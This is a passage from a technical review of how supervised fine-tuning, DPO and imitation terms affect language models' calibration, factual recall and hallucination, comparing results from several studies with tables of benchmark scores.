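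Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are especially overconfident about answers presented as their own, and Xie and colleagues' question presented answers this way. Training on labeled verdicts may have removed some of that bias, but it is unclear how much it would help when confidence comes from the probability of the answer itself.

DPO was also at a disadvantage. In every mathematics and trivia pair, the rejected response was an empty string, so DPO could teach the model to prefer a right answer to no answer, but not to a wrong one. It also trained on half as many prompts as SFT, because each pair took up two places in a batch of the same size.

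Accuracy depended on the source of the imitated text. When the researchers used the worked solutions supplied with GSM8K, accuracy on that benchmark fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they sampled solutions from the model itself and kept one that reached the right answer, it rose to 94.6%. Correcting calibration with the supplied solutions would therefore have made the model less accurate. The SFT run lasted only about one and a half passes through the data, which limited memorization.

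### Labels, reasoning and a second test

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) got similar results with other data. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on only 500 labeled examples, either multiple-choice commonsense questions or prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. On the commonsense questions, SFT lowered the smallest model's ECE from 0.299 to 0.074 and the largest model's from 0.168 to 0.060. GRPO lowered them only to 0.244 and 0.148.

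The improvement carried over to benchmarks the models hadn't trained on, though SFT's advantage over GRPO varied. On a safety test, the largest model's ECE was 0.068 after SFT and 0.135 after GRPO. On a set of science questions, the two were nearly equal, at 0.043 and 0.049. GRPO was about three points more accurate on average.

In this experiment each demonstration was a single token, such as a letter or "Safe", and the confidence was the probability of that token. The loss therefore directly trained the probability that the researchers tested, which is the most favorable setting for the proper-scoring argument. The GRPO models also wrote out their reasoning before deciding, while the SFT models answered directly. Yaldiz and colleagues found that after a chain of reasoning the final token only restates a decision already made, so its probability is close to 1 however doubtful the reasoning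 was. Some of the difference between SFT and GRPO may therefore come from whether the models reasoned before answering.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measured the confidence of reasoning models at several stages of an answer and found that no training method was best at every stage. Models trained with reinforcement learning were poorly calibrated before they began reasoning, but their confidence was the most useful once the reasoning was complete. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's correct reasoning made the finished chains of reasoning resemble one another, so confidence in right and wrong ones overlapped. The advantage SFT has in tests of short answers may therefore shrink or reverse when a model reasons at length before answering.

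### Fine-tuning after preference training as a repair

Xiao and colleagues tested SFT as a separate step after preference training, partly because developers often have access only to the final model. They trained four poorly calibrated open models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly about academic and medical subjects, and applied the loss only to the letter of the right answer. They then tested the models on other questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions.

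| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ARC-Challenge ECE before | ARC-Challenge ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.042 |

The repair reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14–20% to 2–7% and raised accuracy by one to four points. It also kept most of the gains from preference training. GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's answers to the original's 46% to 62% of the time, with no consistent loss.

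Temperature scaling achieved nearly three-quarters of fine-tuning's reduction in average ECE on the first set of questions, without retraining the model. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out questions, which softens every probability without changing any answer. Average ECE fell from 0.174 to 0.080, compared with 0.045 for fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning for Vicuna and slightly better for Llama, but much worse for Olmo2 and Mistral. Xiao and colleagues didn't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning improved the ranking of answers or mainly rescaled the confidence.

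Xiao and colleagues explain when the repair can work by considering the most accurate model that is perfectly calibrated. They call its accuracy, $a^*$, the threshold. A model below the threshold is "calibratable", meaning it can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, while a model above it is "non-calibratable" and has to lose some accuracy to reach zero ECE. They prove that for any accuracy $a$ there is a model whose probabilities differ from the perfectly calibrated model's by at most $2\,|a^* - a|$ on their measure, and that this difference is an upper limit on one version of ECE. For example, if the threshold is 60%, some model with 50% accuracy has an ECE of at most 0.2 on that version.

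The distinction is less informative than it looks, because the threshold is defined as the highest accuracy at which perfect calibration is possible, so no model above it can be perfectly calibrated. High accuracy does not itself cause miscalibration, since a model that was always right and always certain would have an ECE of zero. The theory gives no way to find the threshold except by training models and measuring them, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how it depends on the architecture and the training method.

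Their experiments with heavier training are more useful to a developer. When they applied the loss to the text of the questions as well as the answers, for five passes through the data, accuracy on the first set of questions rose to between 83% and 91%, but ECE was 9% to 12%. The SFT loss alone, though a proper scoring rule, produced models that were more accurate but much less well calibrated than those trained on only the answer letters. Memorization is a likely cause. A version of this training with an added calibration penalty raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83% on these questions but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge. Near-duplicates between the training and test questions would produce that pattern.

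All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, which have fixed options and one right answer. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the repair can extend to free-form answers if the developer can label enough of them as right or wrong.

### The untested combination

None of these experiments measured the calibration of a model trained with DPO and an imitation term together, and a search found no published measurement of this kind. The argument that the term protects calibration therefore rests on the effects of SFT alone, usually applied after preference training.

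The order matters because DPO no longer counteracts SFT when SFT comes last. Even a small SFT weight would then bring the model to the frequencies in the demonstrations with enough training. When SFT is applied during preference training, DPO keeps pushing the model away from those frequencies, and the model settles between them and what DPO favors. In the example of the capitals, an SFT weight of 0.01 left the model almost as overconfident as DPO alone.

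The content of the demonstrations matters at least as much. SFT improved calibration when the demonstrations were verified answers or verdicts and the model started out overconfident. Results on chat data are worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, SFT on a broad mixture of instructions made a well-calibrated base model wrong more often in its most confident answers. Vicuna-7B is a similar case. Xiao and colleagues count it among the models trained with RLHF, but they also say its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. If that description is right, imitating chat answers, without RLHF, produced a model with an ECE of 0.142.

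These results are compatible if SFT moves a model's confidence towards that of its demonstrations, whether the model starts out more or less confident than they are. Chat answers mostly give a single answer firmly, so imitating them can make a cautious base model overconfident, but may still moderate a model that DPO has made even more overconfident. Preferred responses are also chat answers, so adding an imitation term on them is likely to leave a model somewhat better calibrated than DPO alone would, but worse calibrated than the base model.

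A developer who needs reliable confidence now has much stronger evidence for adding a short SFT stage on labeled answers after preference training than for using the imitation term. That stage requires correct labels, which preference data don't supply. Another option is to change what the preference pairs compare. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added statements of high or low confidence to the responses in each pair, then trained a DPO model on the pairs with a modified loss. This lowered ECE on all six datasets it tested.

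## Tests of the term on factual recall and truthfulness

Researchers have not tested how the imitation term affects calibration, but they have compared how many questions models answer correctly with and without it. Three sets of experiments are relevant to factual accuracy, and each trained models to imitate a different kind of text: ordinary documents, preferred chat answers, or a model's own correct answers to factual questions.

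### InstructGPT and its pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues made an early comparison when they built InstructGPT. They trained one version of GPT-3 with only SFT on the contractors' demonstrations, and a second with SFT followed by PPO. For a third, which they named InstructGPT, they mixed PPO with updates that imitate pretraining text. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models (175 billion parameters), with a few solved examples in the prompt.

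| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The pretraining updates recovered all of the loss on SQuAD 2.0 and HellaSwag and most of it on the other two. None of these tests measures factual recall, because SQuAD 2.0 and DROP supply the passage to answer from. SQuAD 2.0 comes closest to testing honesty, because some of its questions have no answer in the passage and the prompt included an instruction to reply "Not in background" to those. PPO's low score could mean that the model read the passages less accurately or that it made up answers to unanswerable questions, and the score alone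 can't distinguish between the two.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for pretraining updates. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient to 2.0, 100 times the default. The reward dropped considerably, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD 2.0 still did not recover. Pretraining updates with a weight of 20 or more restored both scores. This makes sense because the KL penalty acts only on answers to the training prompts, which were customers' requests, and only 2.6% of such requests were questions about a supplied text. Training on pretraining text before PPO was not enough either, since PPO lowered the scores of models that had already trained on demonstrations mixed with 10% pretraining text.

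The term had the opposite effect on truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues ran TruthfulQA with several prompts, including one that showed the model six questions with answers and one that told it to say "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The table shows the percentage of the largest models' answers that were true, and the percentage that were both true and informative.

| Model | True, after examples | True and informative, after examples | True, told to abstain | True and informative, told to abstain |
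|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 57.0 | 22.6 |
| SFT | 51.5 | 27.1 | 66.5 | 25.7 |
| PPO | 75.5 | 75.2 | 87.9 | 38.2 |
| PPO with pretraining text | 71.2 | 68.9 | 81.5 | 49.4 |

Imitating pretraining text lowered the share of true answers at all three model sizes and with all three prompts tested. Popular misconceptions in the text could explain this, but part of the change came from the model answering more often. When told to abstain if unsure, the largest model made false statements on 18.5% of questions with the pretraining updates and 12.1% without them. With the updates, it also gave useful true answers more often (49.4% against 38.2%). Whether this is a loss of honesty depends on how one weighs false statements against abstentions.

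The size of the loss is uncertain because an automatic judge produced these scores. Ouyang and colleagues note in their acknowledgements that the automatic scores overstated the gains from PPO. Human raters found only small improvements over GPT-3, except that the smallest model with pretraining updates did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. A loss is therefore plausible, at least for small models, but the gaps in the table are probably too wide.

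### Fewer inventions from demonstrations alone

On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, the SFT model made things up least often. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, reports made-up content in 41.4% of GPT-3's answers, 17.2% of InstructGPT's and 7.8% of the SFT model's, combining all model sizes. (The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT.) Even with pretraining text mixed into its preference training, InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the SFT model, which only imitated demonstrations.

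The order changed on TruthfulQA. The SFT model scored 20.6% in the post's results, slightly below GPT-3's 22.4% and half of InstructGPT's 41.3%. Short answers may explain both results. Ouyang and colleagues suspected from their toxicity tests that the SFT model gave very short or degenerate responses. A short answer makes fewer claims that a rater can mark as unsupported, but it is also less likely to count as informative. Raters still judged 88% of the SFT model's answers appropriate for a customer assistant, against 90% for InstructGPT, so the model was not simply failing at its job. But the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer in 73% of direct comparisons.

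This result is the most favorable one for demonstrations in the InstructGPT work, and people wrote those demonstrations with care. It doesn't show that the benefit would remain if a developer used them in an imitation term during PPO, because InstructGPT's term imitated documents instead.

### Preferred chat answers on three models

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) got conflicting results when they tried the usual recipe, DPO plus imitation of the preferred responses, on three open models. They trained each model on UltraFeedback for one epoch, then measured the change in average accuracy on seven benchmarks covering academic subjects, school science and common sense. They also used AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's bias towards longer answers.

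| Starting model | Accuracy change, DPO | Accuracy change, DPO + imitation | Win rate before | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, DPO + imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −2.80 | +3.88 | 18.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −3.25 | +0.53 | 18.8% | 21.7% | 4.1% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | −1.58 | −4.89 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 2.7% |

With the imitation term, Mistral gained on all seven benchmarks and OLMo lost on all seven. On the four closest to factual recall, which ask about science and academic subjects, the term turned Mistral's average loss of 3.2 points into a gain of 3.8 but increased OLMo's average loss from 2.0 points to 6.5. Standard errors on individual benchmarks are mostly below 1.5 points, so the choice of questions does not explain gaps this large, but these errors don't account for variation between training runs.

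A model can gain on a multiple-choice benchmark like MMLU without recovering any facts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 43% on MMLU before preference training on UltraFeedback, far below the almost 70% that Meta published, which suggests that the test format held it back. DPO alone then added 4.7 points, and DPO with imitation added 5.6. UltraFeedback is a collection of general chat prompts, so it is more likely that both kinds of training made the model better at choosing from the options in this format.

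Llama's win rate of 4.1% is the most alarming number in the table, but there is reason to distrust it. Im and colleagues also measured how often training raised the probability of the preferred response by more than that of the rejected one. For Llama, DPO did so on 74.7% of UltraFeedback pairs and DPO with imitation on 37.7%. Chance would give 50%, and SFT on the preferred responses should if anything have favored them, so something seems to have gone wrong in this run. The paper also gives two different win rates for Llama trained with DPO and imitation on AlpacaEval 1, an older and easier version of the test. One is 76.4%, well below the starting model's 90.0%, and the other is 93.5%. For Mistral and OLMo, the two figures agree to within a point. The loss on OLMo is therefore better evidence against the term than the result on Llama.

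The paper doesn't report the imitation weight, which makes all three results hard to use. Im and colleagues chose their settings by the win rate on AlpacaEval 1, not by how well they preserved knowledge. They also tried learning rates up to 0.000001 for Llama and OLMo, more than three times the highest they tried for Mistral. The model that gained from imitation may simply have been the one that training changed the least.

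### Holding the pair's total probability fixed

Im and colleagues wanted to prevent likelihood displacement without always pushing the preferred response up. Their alternative penalizes any change in the combined probability of the two responses. Let $P$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, as in ORPO, and let $\nu$ be the weight of the penalty. They add to a length-averaged version of the DPO loss

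$$\nu\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)+P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)+P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Suppose there are three possible one-word answers, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only comparison prefers the second to the first. DPO could lower the first to 0.1 and the second to 0.2, which leaves 0.7 for the third answer, which nobody has judged. The pair's total has fallen from 0.7 to 0.3, and the penalty is $0.72\,\nu$. If the first answer instead falls to 0.1 and the second rises to 0.6, the total is unchanged and the penalty is zero. An imitation term would keep pushing the second answer's probability towards 1, whereas the penalty stops pushing when the pair's total is 0.7 and pulls it back down if it goes higher.

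The guarantee is much weaker for long responses. If the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a 100-token response drops from 0.50 to 0.49, the whole response becomes about 7.5 times less probable. If this happens to both responses, the penalty is only $0.0004\,\nu$. Im and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee to keep training stable, since whole-response probabilities are tiny and very sensitive to length.

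The results are better than DPO's on all three models. Average accuracy changed by −0.98 points on Mistral, +3.04 on Llama and +0.72 on OLMo, and AlpacaEval 2 win rates rose to 25.5%, 25.0% and 9.9%. On Mistral, though, the imitation term preserved accuracy far better. DPO-Positive, which protects the preferred response only when it falls below its reference probability, was the only one of these methods to improve average accuracy on every model, by 0.8 to 1.4 points, but it left win rates at or below their starting values.

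It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. The new loss also averages DPO's log-probabilities over tokens, and when Im and colleagues kept that change but set $\nu$ to zero, win rates were only 0.7 to 1.9 points lower. They did not make this comparison for the accuracy benchmarks. Adding the same penalty to SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model, raised Llama's accuracy but lowered OLMo's by four points.

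Their analysis of individual tokens may matter more for honesty than the method itself. On Llama, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but in a typical response the worst-hit token lost about 10, which makes it some 22,000 times less probable. A few such tokens account for much of the fall in a preferred response's probability. On Mistral, Im and colleagues listed the 5% of tokens that lost most. The commonest were full stops, line breaks, "the" and commas. Punctuation, spacing and function words made up more than a third of the list, and most of the rest were words or pieces of words. A large fall in the probability of a preferred answer can therefore happen without much change to the facts in it, and an imitation term that reverses the fall may be restoring punctuation. (The penalty softened these extreme losses on OLMo but made them worse on Mistral, where the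 average among the listed tokens went from −4.1 to −6.0.)

### Right and wrong answers from the model itself

The most direct test of the term on factual recall is in *Self-Memory Alignment*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They built a dataset called FactualBench by having GPT-4 write 181,000 questions in Chinese, each with a short standard answer, from popular entries in an online encyclopedia. One question is in which year the first microwave quantum amplifier was made (1954). For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the model at a high temperature, which makes the answers more varied, and another model marked them against the standard answer. Each preference pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model.

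Baichuan1, a Chinese chat model, often answered a question wrongly on its first try but correctly in one of eight varied attempts. These questions have so many possible answers that luck is an unlikely explanation. Zhang and colleagues therefore see training as a way to bring out facts the model already has. They compared several losses for doing this on about 99,000 questions. HalluQA, in the last column, is a set of 450 Chinese questions designed, like TruthfulQA, to provoke false answers.

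| Training of Baichuan1 | FactualBench | TruthfulQA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 30.2% | 32.0% |
| SFT on one correct answer per question | 51.3% | 31.5% | 30.0% |
| DPO | 58.3% | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| DPO + imitation of correct answers | 57.2% | 34.8% | 38.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 54.7% | 37.3% | 36.7% |

DPO improved recall by ten points and truthfulness by nearly six. The imitation term added nothing to either, but it did no clear harm. With the term, the model got nine fewer questions right on TruthfulQA and three fewer on HalluQA, which could easily be chance, and even the gap of 1.1 points on FactualBench is within the likely sampling error. The drop of 3.6 points from doing SFT first is less likely to be chance. SFT alone improved recall less than a third as much as DPO did, so most of the gain in recall came from comparing right answers with wrong ones.

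Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the model having written both answers in each pair. Training on such pairs doesn't pull the model towards unfamiliar text, and it gives the model little opportunity to lower the loss just by suppressing the rejected answers, so there was no overoptimization for the term to prevent. This explanation is consistent with the theory that DPO resembles SFT when rejected responses are fresh samples from the model, since an explicit imitation term would then repeat something DPO already does.

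The imitation term was also weak. Zhang and colleagues gave it one-tenth of the learning rate they used for DPO, which is roughly equivalent to an imitation weight of 0.1. If their software averaged log-probabilities over tokens, the imitation term for a 20-token answer had only a tenth of DPO's strength at the start of training. A stronger term might have had a visible effect, good or bad.

FactualBench counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, but Zhang and colleagues found such evasions in only about 1% of responses. If that share held after training, a model with 58% accuracy still gave false answers to roughly four in ten questions. The training made the model right more often but didn't teach it to recognize which questions it would get wrong. The training data were also imperfect. A check of 1,000 generated questions found about 86% to be high quality.

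### Correct answers from another source

The same researchers then trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a stronger model than Baichuan1, on 24,000 questions, varying whether the answers came from Qwen2 itself, Baichuan1, or the dataset. The SFT runs imitated only answers marked as correct.

| Training of Qwen2 | FactualBench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 52.8% |
| SFT on its own answers | 55.4% | 50.3% |
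| SFT on Baichuan1's answers | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| SFT on the dataset's answers | 50.4% | 19.6% |
| DPO on its own answers | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| DPO on Baichuan1's answers | 58.2% | 53.9% |
| DPO on the dataset's answers | 55.8% | 52.1% |

Training Qwen2 to imitate correct answers with SFT made it less accurate in every case, and severely so when Qwen2 had not written the answers itself. Using DPO to compare right and wrong answers by the same outside author did almost no harm and sometimes helped. When both answers in a pair share a style, the style largely cancels out of the DPO loss and the factual difference remains. SFT uses only one answer, so the model learns the style along with the fact.

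After imitating Baichuan1, Qwen2 performed much like Baichuan1 wherever it had to write its own answer.

| Test | Qwen2 before | Qwen2 after imitating Baichuan1 | Baichuan1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactualBench | 56.3% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 52.8% | 29.9% | 30.2% |
| AlignBench (general ability, out of 10) | 6.69 | 4.98 | 5.03 |
| CMMLU (multiple choice) | 80.9% | 77.5% | 48.9% |

Qwen2 lost 23 points on TruthfulQA but only three on CMMLU, a Chinese exam similar to MMLU, where it kept nearly all of its lead. It apparently still had the knowledge but had adopted the weaker model's way of answering, including its tendency to repeat misconceptions. The roughly 15,000 answers it imitated were all correct as far as the checker could tell, so removing false demonstrations would not have prevented this.

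Zhang and colleagues also blame the damage from the dataset's answers on style, since those answers were shorter and plainer than the model's own. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and a bare answer leaves no room to correct it. Unfamiliar facts may also have contributed, since Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training on new knowledge can encourage hallucination.

Some of the reported losses are failures of format. Zhang and colleagues also trained Baichuan1 on answers it had written when given the encyclopedia entry. SFT on these answers raised FactualBench to 55.6% and TruthfulQA to 36.6%, which is about as good as DPO on TruthfulQA. The average over six benchmarks still fell by 5.7 points, because the score on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether an answer contains a hallucination, dropped from 50% to 10%. Without HaluEval, the average would have risen by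 1.2 points. Guessing would score about 50% on HaluEval, and the marking counts any reply without a recognizable yes or no as wrong, so the model had most likely stopped answering in the required form.

The worst result came from running DPO with the dataset's correct answers as preferred and Baichuan1's own mistakes as rejected. Accuracy on FactualBench fell from 48.2% to 5.4%. Because the two sources also differed in style, the model could lower the loss by avoiding its usual way of writing, whatever the facts. An imitation term might have prevented much of this collapse, since SFT on the same correct answers raised FactualBench accuracy to 55.9%. But it might also have caused some of SFT's harm to TruthfulQA, which fell to 21.3% in that run. Zhang and colleagues tried the combined loss only on the model's own answers, where DPO was already working well.

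### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how much preference training had lowered the scores. GPT-3 lost up to 18 points on the reading tests under PPO, and Mistral lost almost three under DPO, so a term that limited how much the model changed had losses to recover. By contrast, DPO on Baichuan1's own answers improved its results on every benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used. The starting model matters because it affects the size of the loss, but that doesn't explain why OLMo lost little under DPO and three times as much with imitation.

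Who wrote the imitated text explains more of the results. Qwen2's results suggest that imitation makes a model answer more like whoever wrote the text, so it should help when the author answers better than the model and hurt when the author answers worse. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models of 2023 and earlier, and many were probably worse than what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would have written, which may have contributed to Llama's low win rate. OLMo again does not fit well, because it started as the weakest of the three models and had the most to gain from better answers, yet its win rate also fell. An excessive weight or learning rate would be a simpler explanation, but nobody can check it because the term's weight is not available.

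Whether a training run appears to help or harm a model can depend on the benchmark. Training InstructGPT to imitate documents improved its reading scores but made its answers to TruthfulQA less truthful. Training Qwen2 to imitate Baichuan1 barely changed its exam results but nearly halved its TruthfulQA score. Im and colleagues used seven benchmarks, all of which are multiple-choice, like the exam, and always require an answer. Mistral's gain of 3.88 points therefore suggests that it kept its knowledge or became better at taking tests, but doesn't show whether it would state more or fewer falsehoods when answering a user's open-ended question.

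## Choosing the text to imitate

Training a model on true demonstrations can still make it less truthful. One cause in Zhang and colleagues' tests of Qwen2 was an unfamiliar style. Another cause is unfamiliar facts, because the SFT loss trains the model to state things it had not already learned. The model may then keep making unsupported claims when nobody has supplied the right answer.

### A true sentence that the model doesn't know

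OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, includes a short answer that correctly gives dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on this figure by asking it five differently worded questions and sampling two answers to each. All ten answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy.

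Suppose that at this point in the demonstration the model gives "85" a probability of 0.02 and gives vague wording such as "most" a probability of 0.20. The token "85" then adds 3.91 to the SFT loss, far more than a familiar token would. The model can lower this loss by memorizing the figure, which helps with one question. It can also become more likely to give an exact figure wherever one would fit, which lowers the loss on every demonstration that contains one.

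The model also becomes readier to give exact figures on new questions, where the figures it memorized don't help. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers were vague and training replaces them with exact figures. If the model's guesses at unfamiliar figures are right 10% of the time, it gains two correct figures and 18 false ones. An imitation term uses the same loss, so it carries the same risk.

### Training on known and unknown facts

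The classic test of this idea is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), in which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question about 170 times, with varied examples in the prompt. They classed the 36% of facts it never got right as unknown, and divided the rest into "highly known", "maybe known" and "weakly known", depending on how reliably the model's most likely answer was right.

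They then trained separate models on each kind of fact, with the same number of examples, and tested them on other questions. They stopped training when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy, early stopping | Accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
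| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known facts wrong, although it had answered them reliably before training. The damage appeared late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the data were unknown facts and training stopped early, removing those facts made almost no difference. Across all the mixtures, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each tenth of the dataset made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for each tenth made up of known facts it had learned.

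Short training therefore gives some protection, and most preference training is short. The best training data were facts that the model recalled only some of the time. Training on them taught the model to recall similar facts more reliably, raising its accuracy on "maybe known" test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions and changing their answers to "I don't know". With a half-and-half mixture and early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the change, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all test questions, false answers fell from 57% to 22% and correct answers from 43% to 36%.

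### Guessing or interference

Models trained on unknown facts may not be learning to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, propose instead that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They trained models on invented facts about places, which had either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes for names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but even a million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting. If the models had been learning to guess, both kinds of facts should have caused mistakes.

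This is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting in short-answer tests. It doesn't rule out a habit of guessing elsewhere, because Kaplan and colleagues measured errors only on facts the model had known before. If a model stopped abstaining on questions whose answers it never knew, its score on that measure would not get worse.

If interference is the problem, a developer may be able to train on new facts and still protect the old ones. In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier copy's probabilities reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the same penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the judge model less likely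 to prefer the answers.

This penalty preserves the earlier model's whole distribution over next tokens, whereas imitation rewards a single token at each step. *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same Wikipedia passages. Training Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions alone lowered its TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%. Adding imitation of the passages to that training lowered the score further, to 32.9%, while matching the original model's probabilities on them left it at 51.6%. Imitating ordinary documents had helped InstructGPT with reading comprehension, but here it made recall worse.

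Some of these losses come from the form of the model's answers, not from false beliefs. Chen and colleagues examined 300 TriviaQA questions that the model got right before the medical training and wrong after it. In 77% of them, the problem was a wordy answer or one in the wrong format, and showing the model four solved examples recovered 90% of the answers. Gekhman and colleagues' results are less open to this objection because their training and test questions had the same format.

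### Human answers and the model's own

If unfamiliar facts cause the harm, a model should do better when it imitates answers it wrote itself. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this on biographies, which they scored with FActScore. An automatic checker splits each answer into short claims and looks them up in Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims in each answer that the checker finds to be true, averaged across answers.

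Their first test used Llama-2-7B. The pretrained model scored 39.1% on its own and 55.4% when it could look up documents. But after SFT on the biographies written with documents, the model scored 35.7%, slightly below the 37.9% it scored after SFT on those written without them. The difference was larger under DPO. When the preferred response was written with documents and the rejected one without, the score fell to 23.5%. When the unaided model wrote both and the checker chose the better one, the score rose to 41.6%.

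Lin and colleagues then trained Llama-2-70B on about 3,200 OASST1 prompts. They trained one version on volunteers' answers, another on the pretrained model's own answers, and a third on a mixture in which the model answered the factual prompts and volunteers answered the rest. The win rate in the table is how often a judge model preferred a version's answer to a general instruction over the first version's answer.

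| Source of the demonstrations | Win rate | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.0% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| The model itself | 48.1% | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.5% |
| Mixture | 51.2% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |

The mixture removed about a quarter of the false claims, but also one true claim per biography. Most of the benefit remained after preference training. After the same kind of DPO for following instructions, the model that started from the mixture scored 46.3% and the one that started from human answers scored 42.3%. On FAVA, another set of knowledge questions, however, the human answers and the mixture gave nearly equal scores (54.4% and 54.2%).

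### Rewriting demonstrations to fit the model

Becker and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain in 2026 but could not. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on nearly the same data, 3,468 first turns from OASST1, and compared ordinary SFT with four ways of fitting the demonstrations to what the model knows.

- FLAME replaces human answers to factual prompts with the model's own.
- Evidence Rewrite also starts from the model's own answers, which the model first expands. It then checks each claim against Wikipedia, and another model writes a new answer from the claims that pass.
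- UNIT-cut, an older method, starts from the human answer and removes claims to which the model gives a low probability.
- Recall Rewrite also starts from the human answer but removes the claims that the model can't recall when questioned.

Recall Rewrite is the most elaborate of these. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini splits each human answer into claims and picks out those that require knowledge. It writes five questions about each of these, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim passes if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the human answer without the failed claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

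This process kept 79% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 demonstrations into refusals. The dark matter answer lost its final sentence and was otherwise unchanged. An answer that correctly named the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" as the source of some lyrics became a refusal, because the base model had attributed them to U2 all ten times.

The researchers tested the trained models on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 people, products, places and other subjects. They used an automatic checker to count true and false claims, leaving out any it couldn't classify.

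| Training | Biographies refused | True claims | Share true | WildHalu refused | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

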